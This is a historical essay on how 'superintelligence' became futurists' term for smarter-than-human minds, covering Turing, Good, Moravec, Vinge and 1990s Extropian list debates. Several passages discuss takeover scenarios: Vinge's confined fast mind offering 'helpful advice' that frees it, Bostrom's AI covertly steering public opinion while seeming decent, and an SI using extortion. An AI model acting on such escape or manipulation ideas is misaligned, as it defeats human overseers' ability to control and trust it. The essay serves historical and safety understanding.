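# How "superintelligence" became the futurists' word for smarter-than-human minds, 1951 to 2014

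## Where the word and the idea came from: dictionaries, Turing and Good

Superintelligence, as futurists and AI researchers now use the word, is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The word is about two centuries old, and for most of that time it had nothing to do with machines. The idea that a machine might out-think people also predates the use of this word for it. The novelist Samuel Butler explored the idea in the 1860s, the mathematician Alan Turing presented it on British radio in 1951, and the statistician I. J. Good based an argument on it in 1965, using his own term. A history of either the word or the idea therefore has to distinguish between them.

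Much of the later history involves transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to exceed present human limits. Many of them also discussed uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, as another way to create minds greater than ours.

### The word in dictionaries and newspapers

Brigitte Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, reviewed the Oxford English Dictionary's record of the word and then searched Nexis, a database of news articles. The dictionary's earliest sense, from 1822, is a super-intelligent being, usually spiritual, and in particular God as the creator of an intelligent design. The supporting quotation, about providence, includes the phrase "the Divine Superintelligence". A second sense, from 1839, is the capacity to grasp what lies outside the normal human range through spiritual or paranormal insight. The third, from about 1876, is "greater than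 normal intelligence; great intellectual power or ability". Merriam-Webster also dates the word's first known use to about 1822.

Nerlich calls the 1876 sense the modern one, which fits the everyday word but is a poor match for what futurists mean. The dictionary's examples concern clever people, or people who think themselves clever. A writer in 1916 mocked the Germans for their belief in "their super-intelligence and their Kultur", and a quotation from 2007 is about the computer whizzes and nerds of the movies. Superintelligence of this kind is near the top of the human range. The two older senses refer to something beyond that range, and in the first of them the word names a being as well as a quality. Both features returned when people began to apply the word to machines.

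The earliest newspaper use that Nerlich found is from a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a science-fiction novel by Algis Budrys. Its hero is a newsman who steers world events with the help of Domino, a self-aware artificial intelligence that began as a modest telephone device and can now get into any computerized equipment. The reviewer admired Budrys's ability "not only to posit superintelligence but to dramatize it convincingly", so the word could already describe a machine. Newspapers may have used it earlier, because the Nexis database holds little newspaper text from before the late 1970s.

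A 1981 newspaper article covered the futurists' subject and used their word for it, describing a "coming debate" about "creating superintelligence". According to the article, people would have to decide, decades or centuries later, whether to build extremely intelligent machines. Some would see them as a threat to the survival of the species, others as a natural step in our own evolution. Nerlich does not name the newspaper or the person who supplied the quoted wording. The word stayed rare, and the Oxford dictionary's frequency chart shows only a gradual rise between 1920 and 2010.

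Novelists had imagined such minds well before then, usually in human bodies. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is about a boy far more intelligent than any adult he meets. Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is about a superior kind of human, and it is the earliest citation for *homo superior* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction.

### Turing's two talks of 1951

In or about 1951, Turing gave two radio talks in which he described machines out-thinking people. He made a different argument in each, and described the machines taking over in only one.

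Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* aired on 15 May 1951 and again on 3 July. It was the second talk in a series called "Automatic Calculating Machines", whose other speakers included Max Newman, Douglas Hartree and Maurice Wilkes, all prominent in early British computing. The station was the BBC's Third Programme, according to the catalogue entry for the typescript at King's College, Cambridge.

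Turing spent most of the talk arguing that a computer could equal a human mind. A digital computer is universal, he explained, in the sense that with the right programme it can replace any rival calculating machine by working out what that machine would do and printing the same answers. If a brain is a machine of the same general sort, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He acknowledged that this assumes calculation can, in principle, predict what a brain will do, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on quantum-mechanical grounds. The computer would also need enough speed and storage, which Turing guessed would require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. Although nobody yet knew how to write the programme, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typewritten questions so well that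 an examiner would have great difficulty telling it from a man.

Near the end of the talk, Turing discussed why people dislike the idea of machines that think. He said such a machine might "think more intelligently than we do". Even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel humbled. He compared this to being superseded by the pig or the rat. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen, but nobody worries about it because it would take several million years. The danger from machines was closer, he said, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. Turing thus allowed about fifty years for machines to imitate people and up to a thousand for machines to supersede them, but he did not explain in this talk how a machine would get from the first stage to the second.

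Turing came closer to an account in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester. Each week a panel discussed a guest's talk; Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Peter Hilton were regulars. *Irony with a Point* (2023), by the historian and philosopher of computing Bernardo Gonçalves, quotes the climax at length. Turing asked his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences of building them.

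Turing had in mind machines that learn. In a 1950 paper he had described a "child machine" that a human teacher would educate, and had compared its starting structure to heredity, the changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution because the experimenter could use intelligence to speed it up. In the lecture, he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would have an advantage because they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He thought people would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He therefore expected the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

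For that last step, the passage refers to a novel but gives no reason why cleverer machines would end up in charge.

Butler had published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863 and reworked it as *The Book of the Machines*, a part of *Erewhon* (1872). He treated machines as a kingdom, like plants or animals, that evolves and may in time displace us. The people of Erewhon have heeded the warning and destroyed their machinery. Turing was fond of the book in his late teens, and his mother thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed the machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper. Turing took from Butler the idea that machines may displace us and the habit of regarding them as a rival species, and he added the child machine and its teacher.

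Turing had no special name for a machine cleverer than people. In the BBC talk he wrote of "a machine that thinks", "a thinking machine", and computers that one might fairly call "brains", but he did not use the word "superintelligence". In the lecture's passage about a takeover, he wrote simply of "the machines".

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant that passage seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the vision had become hackneyed and was "no doubt" comic-strip stuff. Diane Proudfoot, in 2015, took Turing to be following Butler in "gentle mockery" of people who panic about runaway machines, though she allowed that the humour had "a serious edge". Both readings rely on tone, and Proudfoot's also relies on the source, since Turing was presumably joking to some extent when he took his ending from a satirical novel. His friend Robin Gandy remembered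 him reading out passages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", but also recalled that Turing was trying to persuade people.

Gonçalves argues that Turing's irony had a serious purpose, and his main evidence is that Turing kept returning to the same themes. In a 1947 lecture, Turing warned that the "masters" who programmed computers were liable to lose their work to the machine, and might protect it with "well chosen gibberish". In a 1948 report, his first listed objection to intelligent machinery was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals, which he attributed to emotion. He repeated it in 1950 as the "heads in the sand" objection. In 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not "eventually compete on equal terms" with the human intellect in any field. He added that a sonnet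 by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean this too seriously, so the argument over his tone began in his lifetime. Gonçalves concludes that Turing believed in the machines and aimed the satire at intellectuals guarding their own position.

The repetition is good evidence that Turing seriously thought machines could surpass people, but weaker evidence that he expected them to take control. The earlier texts describe masters losing their jobs and mankind fearing for its "commanding position", but the lecture is the one that puts machines in charge, in a sentence that depends on a supposition and refers to a novel. The target Gonçalves identifies also fits the lecture, which describes intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job", better than the BBC talk, which describes a humiliation for the whole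 species. Calling the remark a forecast of a takeover probably overstates it. Turing's underlying idea, that machines would pass us quickly once they had begun, does not depend on how the joke is read.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in 1965, in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. It grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft in April 1963. Most of the paper is about how a brain, or an artificial neural network, might physically store memories and meanings. The argument that made it famous takes up one paragraph near the beginning.

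An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a high bar. A machine equal to an average person would not meet it, and neither would one that beat every mathematician at mathematics and did nothing else. From the definition Good went on as follows:

1. The design of machines is itself an intellectual activity.
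2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore surpass people at designing machines, and could design machines better still.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

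The second step is stronger than it may look. People will have designed the first such machine, so a machine that far surpasses human designers should be able to design one better than itself. The third step is weaker. An explosion requires each gain in intelligence to bring a further gain in the ability to design, and the gains must not dwindle as the easy improvements run out. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument for it. He also assumed more than he needed, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process.

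Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

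Much depends on that factor of two, which Good did not derive. A later remark gives it some support. He thought the way a baby becomes familiar with the world was more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development, and inferred that most of the struggle would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. If he was right, the gap between an ordinary mind and an extraordinary one is comparatively small. He also thought that money and complexity could substitute for ingenuity. In his view, a well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and so might a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

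The proviso about docility is odd because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it that way. He did not say how to arrange this, though he saw the danger. To estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, he started from a published valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds and proposed a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an obsolete one. He nonetheless opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated that one would more probably than not exist before the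 end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

From the introduction through the long section on brain theory, Good wrote "ultraintelligent" and sometimes "ultraintelligence", but never "superintelligent". He also applied the adjective to animals, noting that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being and wondering whether some whales were ultraintelligent. His name for the process, "intelligence explosion", has lasted better than the adjective. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion and uses that phrase himself. But when Gizmodo ran an account of Good's 1960s paper from a book by James Barrat, the headline used a later word, referring to "a superintelligent machine". Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), used "ultraintelligent"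 only when quoting Good and introduced the quotation with his own phrase, "superhuman intelligence".

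## What Moravec and Vinge called smarter-than-human minds

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000, but he had no way to measure how far off it was. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to use the speed of computers to estimate when it would arrive. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, relied on Moravec's figures and argued that nobody could foresee what would follow. The Extropians, a transhumanist movement with its own magazine and mailing list, drew on Moravec and Vinge more than on any other writers. Both men used the word "superintelligence" in 1993, Moravec more freely than Vinge, and neither defined it.

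### Moravec's estimate of the brain's power

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would equal people within forty years. He started with the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Its layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and engineers had written programs that do the same for robots, so Moravec could estimate how much computing such a program would need to match the retina's results and speed. He estimated a billion calculations a second, which he noted in *The Universal Robot* was about the speed of a Cray 2, a world-leading supercomputer. He then scaled up by the number of neurons and estimated ten trillion calculations a second for the whole brain.

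The second half of the method was to extrapolate the growth of computing power. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) wrote that calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and he saw enough progress in laboratories to sustain that rate for several more decades. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that the whole brain was equivalent to a million personal computers. At his rate, an ordinary personal computer would catch up in about forty years, since a million is a thousand times a thousand. In *Mind Children* he had projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

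Even if Moravec's brain estimate were ten times too low, a thousandfold improvement in computing every twenty years would make up the difference in under seven years. He later raised the estimate tenfold, to 100 trillion, explaining in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By then the cost of computing was also falling faster, and the date for the $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030.

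A much larger error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would change the forecast. In August 1992, the computer company Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take more than sixty years, even if hardware kept improving at the same rate.

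Moravec's predicted dates had also slipped before. In an earlier essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million. He thought electronics could close it in ten years and that human equivalence might come by the next decade.

Fast enough hardware would still need software, and here Moravec had a research programme but no calculation. He thought that conventional AI, which had concentrated on reasoning, had solved about a millionth of the problem. Reasoning is a recent skill that people do badly, whereas seeing and moving are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He therefore expected the fastest progress from robotics, which was adding abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. In *The Age of Robots* he laid out four generations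 of general-purpose robot, with power given in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

| Period | Power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

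Moravec's numbers are rough, since a year later he gave the fourth generation ten times as much computing power without changing its dates. That last generation is the important one because owners could give its robots an instruction as general as "make a smarter robot". Moravec thus reached Good's intelligence explosion through machines with ordinary human competence.

### Humanity's successors

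Moravec thought that people would then have produced "a worthy successor", or else have transformed themselves into something new, depending on one's point of view. Before that, around 2050, he expected robots to do the essential work and people to live on the taxes that automated companies paid. Only people would vote. He had few qualms about holding even "very superior thinking machines" in bondage, since engineers could build a robot to enjoy the role. Each company's software would contain a version of the Laws of Robotics, the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional rules against harming people. Law-abiding companies would band together to suppress a rogue with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals".

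In Moravec's scenario, nobody could expand without limit on Earth. A person who wanted to become an extensible robot would have to give up legal standing as a human, take a severance payment and leave for space. There, former humans would join companies that had lost their parent firms on Earth. Moravec called both the former humans and the companies "Exes". They would redesign themselves continually, and one that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten. He thought the same might routinely happen to people who waited too long to leave Earth.

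Moravec favored going ahead despite these dangers, partly because he did not think anyone could hold back. He saw technology and global competition already removing people from businesses, and expected poorer countries to attract automated industry with lower taxes. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a profile of Moravec, also presented him as believing that robots would displace humans as the dominant form of life, and that this was desirable as well as inevitable. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) started from the idea that the universe is there to be explored but biological humans are badly equipped to explore it.

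Moravec thought people could join the smarter-than-human minds by becoming machines themselves. Surgeons would replace a failing brain bit by bit with electronics that worked at least as well, until only the original thoughts and awareness remained. He called this "downloading", though it is now usually called "uploading".

Moravec's own essay weakens this part of the case. A downloaded human would live in a computer network among artificial intelligences and would have to earn its memory and computing time there. Burdened with a simulated body, it would be like someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, it would drop the body, simplify its senses, and then buy replacements for its innermost mental processes from the AIs. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". If he was right about the economics, joining the machines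 has much the same result as being replaced by them, only more slowly. That would not help anyone who wanted to survive as a human being, though it would not trouble someone who, like Moravec, cared mainly that minds of some kind should flourish. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, considered *Mind Children* a dangerous book.

### Moravec's words

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec called the future inhabitants of the network "disembodied superminds", and called such a mind a "cyberbeing" or a "cybermind". He used neither "superintelligence" nor "superintelligent". He wrote that their affairs are to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria, so he certainly meant something far beyond the cleverest person.

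By June 1993 Moravec was using the futurists' word without comment. *The Age of Robots* contains "superintelligences" twice, "superintelligence" once and "superintelligent" twice. The first superintelligences to appear are companies. To sell to people, they study human psychology so closely that they can steer customers with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Later he called "freely compounding superintelligence" too dangerous for Earth, using the word for a quality, or almost a substance. He therefore used it both for a being and for something a being has, as in the oldest dictionary senses.

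Moravec's five uses of "superintelligence" all come in the parts of the article about 2050 and after, when the robots in his forecast have reached human competence. But he also wrote "superhuman intelligence" there, with no obvious difference in meaning, so "superintelligence" was not yet a technical term for him.

The publisher's description of *Mind Children* refers to "postbiological intelligence", and Moravec still wrote of a "post-biological world" in 1993. Neither phrase shows whether "superintelligence" also appears in the book, so his earliest confirmed use of the word is from 1993.

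### Vinge and the Singularity

In January 1983 Vinge published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, a "Singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives the piece as its earliest citation for the word in this sense. Vinge thought the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

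In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He recalled in 2001 that he had first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an "essential singularity" in human history by the 1950s. Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress speeding up until human affairs could not continue as before, whereas Vinge thought something smarter than people had to cause the singularity.

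He gave the full argument ten years later, in March 1993, at a symposium that a NASA research centre helped to sponsor. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, may "wake up".
- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
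- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Good's argument had covered only the first of these. Vinge thought the third was probably easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human being. He called this approach intelligence amplification and suggested modest first steps, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He had hoped it would also be safer but ended up unsure, because amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", and people have an evolved habit of deadly competition that a newly designed creature might lack.

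Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge's range rests largely on the trend in hardware, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, so the two men's forecasts are not independent. Moravec expected human-class robots between 2030 and 2040, a period that begins about when Vinge's range ends.

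Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will be much faster, and those minds will create still greater ones in less time. He compared the change to the origin of human thought. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He called the event a singularity because it is the point where "our models must be discarded". Moravec, by contrast, discussed what would come after that point, including tax arrangements.

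### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If neurons were as powerful as the minority at the 1992 workshop suspected, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right about the limits of machines, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". If the Singularity could happen, though, he was sure it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but Vinge extended it to a world in which every government understood and feared the threat, without explaining why they could not enforce a ban together.

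The remaining option was to build such a mind and keep it under control. Vinge attributed this plan to Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, whose *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986. In Vinge's summary, Drexler expected superhuman intelligences soon but thought that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. "Superhuman intelligences" and "transhuman devices" are Vinge's words, so they do not show what Drexler called such machines or whether Vinge had picked up "superintelligence" from him.

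Vinge responded to the idea of physical confinement with a thought experiment. You are locked in your house with only a limited data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year for you is about half a minute for them. Over some years of your time, you could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. This assumes that the masters act on the advice, but they have little reason to keep such a prisoner if they never do.

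Vinge believed that building rules into the mind itself, like Asimov's Laws, would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, and human competition would then favour machines without them. Moravec relied on such rules, but in his scheme the law would impose them on every company, which removes some of the competitive pressure.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

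The prisoner in the house is an ordinary human mind running fast. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than a higher clock speed. To explain the difference, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At a million times normal speed, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours. Vinge plainly thought that all this "doggy living" would not add up to any human insight, since the dog would just have many more dog thoughts. Cleverly rewiring the dog's mind might lead to a different result, but that would change the kind of mind it was.

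The example is convincing for dogs but less so for people. A thousand years of human thought has achieved a great deal because people write things down and build on them, and a fast human mind could do the same. It might even work out how to rewire itself. Weak superhumanity could then be a short stage on the way to the strong form, which fits Vinge's guess that a weakly superhuman entity would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time.

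Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe precisely, but he expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. He also expected them to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He found this the most alien part of the future, even in its most optimistic version, because our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay much the same. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity came from considering such minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a similar distinction between weak and strong superintelligence.

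"Superintelligence" occurs only twice in the 1993 essay, both times in the passage about confinement. Vinge first calls fast thinking a "form of superintelligence", then says that "most speculations about superintelligence" seem to assume the weakly superhuman kind. Everywhere else he uses "superhuman", "greater than human" and "superhumanity". Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a revised text of the essay, changes "most speculations" to "many speculations" but keeps "superintelligence".

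Vinge explained "the Singularity" and both kinds of superhumanity, as writers normally do with terms they introduce. He used "superintelligence" as though his audience already knew it, to refer to the general subject on which other people had been speculating. He named none of them, so the essay is good evidence that the word was familiar by early 1993 but not that any particular person had used it. His own terms also let him make the distinction he cared about, between a faster mind and a better one. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, he used still plainer language and spoke of the human era ending with the arrival of something "even smarter than any human".

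## How the Extropian mailing list came to say "superintelligence", 1996 to 1998

In 1993 Vinge mentioned "most speculations about superintelligence" without saying whose they were. The members of the Extropians' mailing list are obvious candidates. They argued about the Singularity for years, and many of their messages survive with exact dates. By the summer of 1996 they were using the word "superintelligence", often abbreviated to "SI", and hardly anyone explained it.

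### A movement fond of new words

The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians who opposed entropy, the tendency of things to run down. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite. Their leader, Max More, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy and moved to California. He and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* and the Extropy Institute, according to the introduction to More's *From Human to Posthuman*. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that the Extropians had their own T-shirts, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and words, such as "smart-faced", meaning having taken cognition-enhancing drugs socially.

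More kept a list of these words, most of which had first appeared in the magazine. He last revised it properly in 1994 and reissued it with light cuts in December 2001. More (2001) defines "Extropian", "Singularity" and "posthuman" (a person of unprecedented physical, intellectual and psychological capacity), but has no entry for "superintelligence". He probably did not cut one, since he said he had removed only a few terms that never caught on and did not seem useful. The Extropians liked to claim the words they coined, and they do not seem to have counted "superintelligence" among them.

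The magazine ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996. No article title in the table of contents in Reboil's *Extropy* contains "superintelligence", although the articles include a review of *Mind Children*, a seven-part series on neural computing and three columns of new words. Titles are weak evidence, and two of the articles add only a little. Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace", published there in March 1993, uses "superminds" instead. Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, wrote of "human-level" AI in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He argued that engineers might learn to copy a brain piece by piece before they understood it well enough to design a mind from scratch. A few willing workers could then copy themselves until wages fell to the lowest level any of them would accept. This scenario needs fast minds and many copies, but no mind better in kind than a human one, so Hanson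 had little need for the word.

In his acknowledgments, Hanson thanked Vinge, Moravec and More for comments on drafts, and credited many of his earlier discussions to the mailing list. The two men who used "superintelligence" in 1993 were therefore in touch with the list's members soon afterwards. A full search of *Extropy* magazine could still find an earlier example. Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, announced scans of most of the early issues, and the scan of *Extropy* (1993), issue 10, has machine-readable text.

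The list is harder to search. More (1999) recalled that it began in 1991 or 1992. Harvey Newstrom, another member, recalled in 1999 that at first only paying members could read it, and that they were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else. He thought that nobody had archived the early days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger member who wrote about how to build AI, compared the loss, in capitals, to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax and said that he had practically all of the early posts himself.

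But More's copy is private, and the public archive starts in 1996. A commenter on Luke's *AI Risk Opportunity* set up a searchable copy and noted that it held posts from 1996 and 1997. Little earlier material has surfaced. In his word list, More credits "cryp" (cryptographic currency) to a post of November 1992, and in June 1994 Wilson forwarded statistics about the list to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts. Neither shows what members called smarter-than-human minds. Members may have first used "superintelligence" up to five years before the earliest use that anyone can now look up.

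### "SI", ">AI" and "superintelligence"

All three labels appear in a thread called *Thinking about the future...*, from August and September 1996. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who kept a large website on the subject, had suggested that our successors would probably occupy a different niche and so would not compete with us directly. On 26 August More replied that there might still be a dangerous period of overlap. He thought "SI" would probably arrive before really good robots, so it would have to exist in the computer networks that people depend on. It might need us for physical work, which would give us a strong position, but it could also exert "massive extortionary power". More therefore wanted "SI researchers" to think about which values and motivations they built in.

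Sandberg agreed the next day but thought that values might be hard to code. He preferred the novelist David Brin's idea of raising an AI somewhat like a child so that it acquired human values. He thought an AI living on the internet might well come to identify with the struggle against online censorship and against Microsoft. He doubted that an SI would resort to extortion, since it could work out that people react irrationally when extorted.

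Neither man expanded the abbreviation, and More used it both for a technology that people would develop and, in the plural, for individual beings. On 3 September Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, used a different label, ">AI", for an AI greater than human. He distinguished a "moderate" >AI, comparable to a very brilliant person, from the kind transhumanists usually had in mind, a machine a million times faster than any human brain and with a correspondingly large memory.

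That evening Eric Watt Forste, who had reviewed books for the magazine, quoted Bostrom's description and replied about "such a superintelligence". He used both "the superintelligence" and "the SI" for the same thing in one sentence, which shows that "SI" stood for "superintelligence". He used the full word for a being four times without comment. When he used it a fifth time, for the quality, he put it in quotation marks and added "whatever that turns out to mean". He apparently found it easier to talk about a superintelligent being than to say what the quality was.

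"SI" was also a broader label than "AI", because it could include enhanced people. A member called Dan, probably the Dan Clemmensen whom Bostrom mentioned elsewhere in the thread, argued that a machine able to improve itself could destroy humanity within weeks. It might do so without malice, as a side effect, unless it had the goal of preserving humanity. Dan extended the argument to "any SI" capable of rapid self-improvement, "not just a straight AI". Nadia Reed Raven St Crow, who quoted him on 4 September, distinguished ">H SI's" from true man-made computers, using the transhumanists' sign for "transhuman", ">H". Two years later Entropyfoe (1998), in *Super intelligences*, quoted Bostrom as saying that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading.

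### Whether police or rival machines could restrain one

The thread's main disagreement was about control. On 30 August, Hanson argued that legal and military deterrence are robust ways of preventing violence and would also work on a malicious machine. In the worst case, he wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it". If that did not deter it, he wrote that we might also kill all its kin, an idea he called ancient.

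Bostrom thought this would work only against a moderate >AI. People would switch off one that misbehaved in a laboratory, and one that ran a banking system might do great economic damage without threatening everybody. A mind a million times faster than ours could be subtler, shifting public attitudes through reasonable-sounding suggestions while looking like "a perfectly decent machine". Its power to do so would depend on how many regularities it could see in human society that look like coincidence to us, and on how close the world already was to a disaster, such as a laboratory virus or a quarrel between China and the United States. He concluded that a single malicious >AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

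Hanson conceded the point for "one mean super-AI" far ahead of the rest of the world, though he thought the same was true of one person with a monopoly on nuclear weapons or "homemade black holes". But he expected no AI to be very far ahead of the others, so they could police each other.

Bostrom answered on 4 September with two scenarios. In the fast one, an AI sets off Good's intelligence explosion, perhaps after getting access to a nanotechnology laboratory, and the contest is over before anyone else knows it has begun. In the slow one, other AIs follow, but they are in effect the offspring of the first and might inherit its values. If a ruthless group made the first AI, that success would make the group more powerful, and its values would tend to spread to later machines. Bostrom also thought it possible that all sufficiently intelligent beings converge on the same values, and that these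 include getting rid of us. In that case, he wondered, "we should perhaps let it happen?"

Bostrom and Hanson agreed about the case of a lone mind with a long lead, but disagreed about whether there would be one. Bostrom's point about inheritance is good if later machines descend from the first, but much weaker if several rival groups build their own machines, as Hanson envisioned.

Forste doubted that the malice would last, because trying to destroy civilization would get in the way of nearly everything else the mind might want to do, much of which would go better with human cooperation. Its other aims would then weaken the destructive one, as bloodlust in people usually gives way to wanting sex, money or power. This argument assumes that the mind has many aims and still needs our help with them. A mind able to destroy civilization might not need that help, and Dan's point about side effects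 applies even to a mind that bears us no ill will.

### The Powers

In November 1996 Yudkowsky used yet another name for smarter-than-human minds, "Powers," which he took from Vinge's fiction, where a Power is a godlike mind. "The Powers will think faster than we do, be smarter," he wrote. He thought it absurd to suppose that they would stop at some intermediate level. Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step would take longer, even for smarter beings.

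Yudkowsky replied with a calculation that assumed computer power doubles every two years and the researchers are themselves computers as capable as people. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the next two take six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years. "Mathematically, I believe it's called a 'singularity'," he wrote. The researchers only had to get faster, not smarter, and he thought this answered the objection. It does not fully answer it, because each doubling may take more work than the last, and building a new chip takes calendar time however fast the designer thinks.

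"SI" sounds like a piece of engineering, without the religious overtones of "Powers." Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson explained the word, so readers of the list evidently knew it too.

### Bostrom and the mind that rewires its own rewards

On 28 January 1997 Bostrom sent the list a post called *Superintelligences' motivation*. He now used the full word instead of ">AI", in both the title and the first sentence, and did not define it. Forste's reply to him the previous September may have contributed to the change, but Bostrom could have met the word in many other places, including Vinge's essay.

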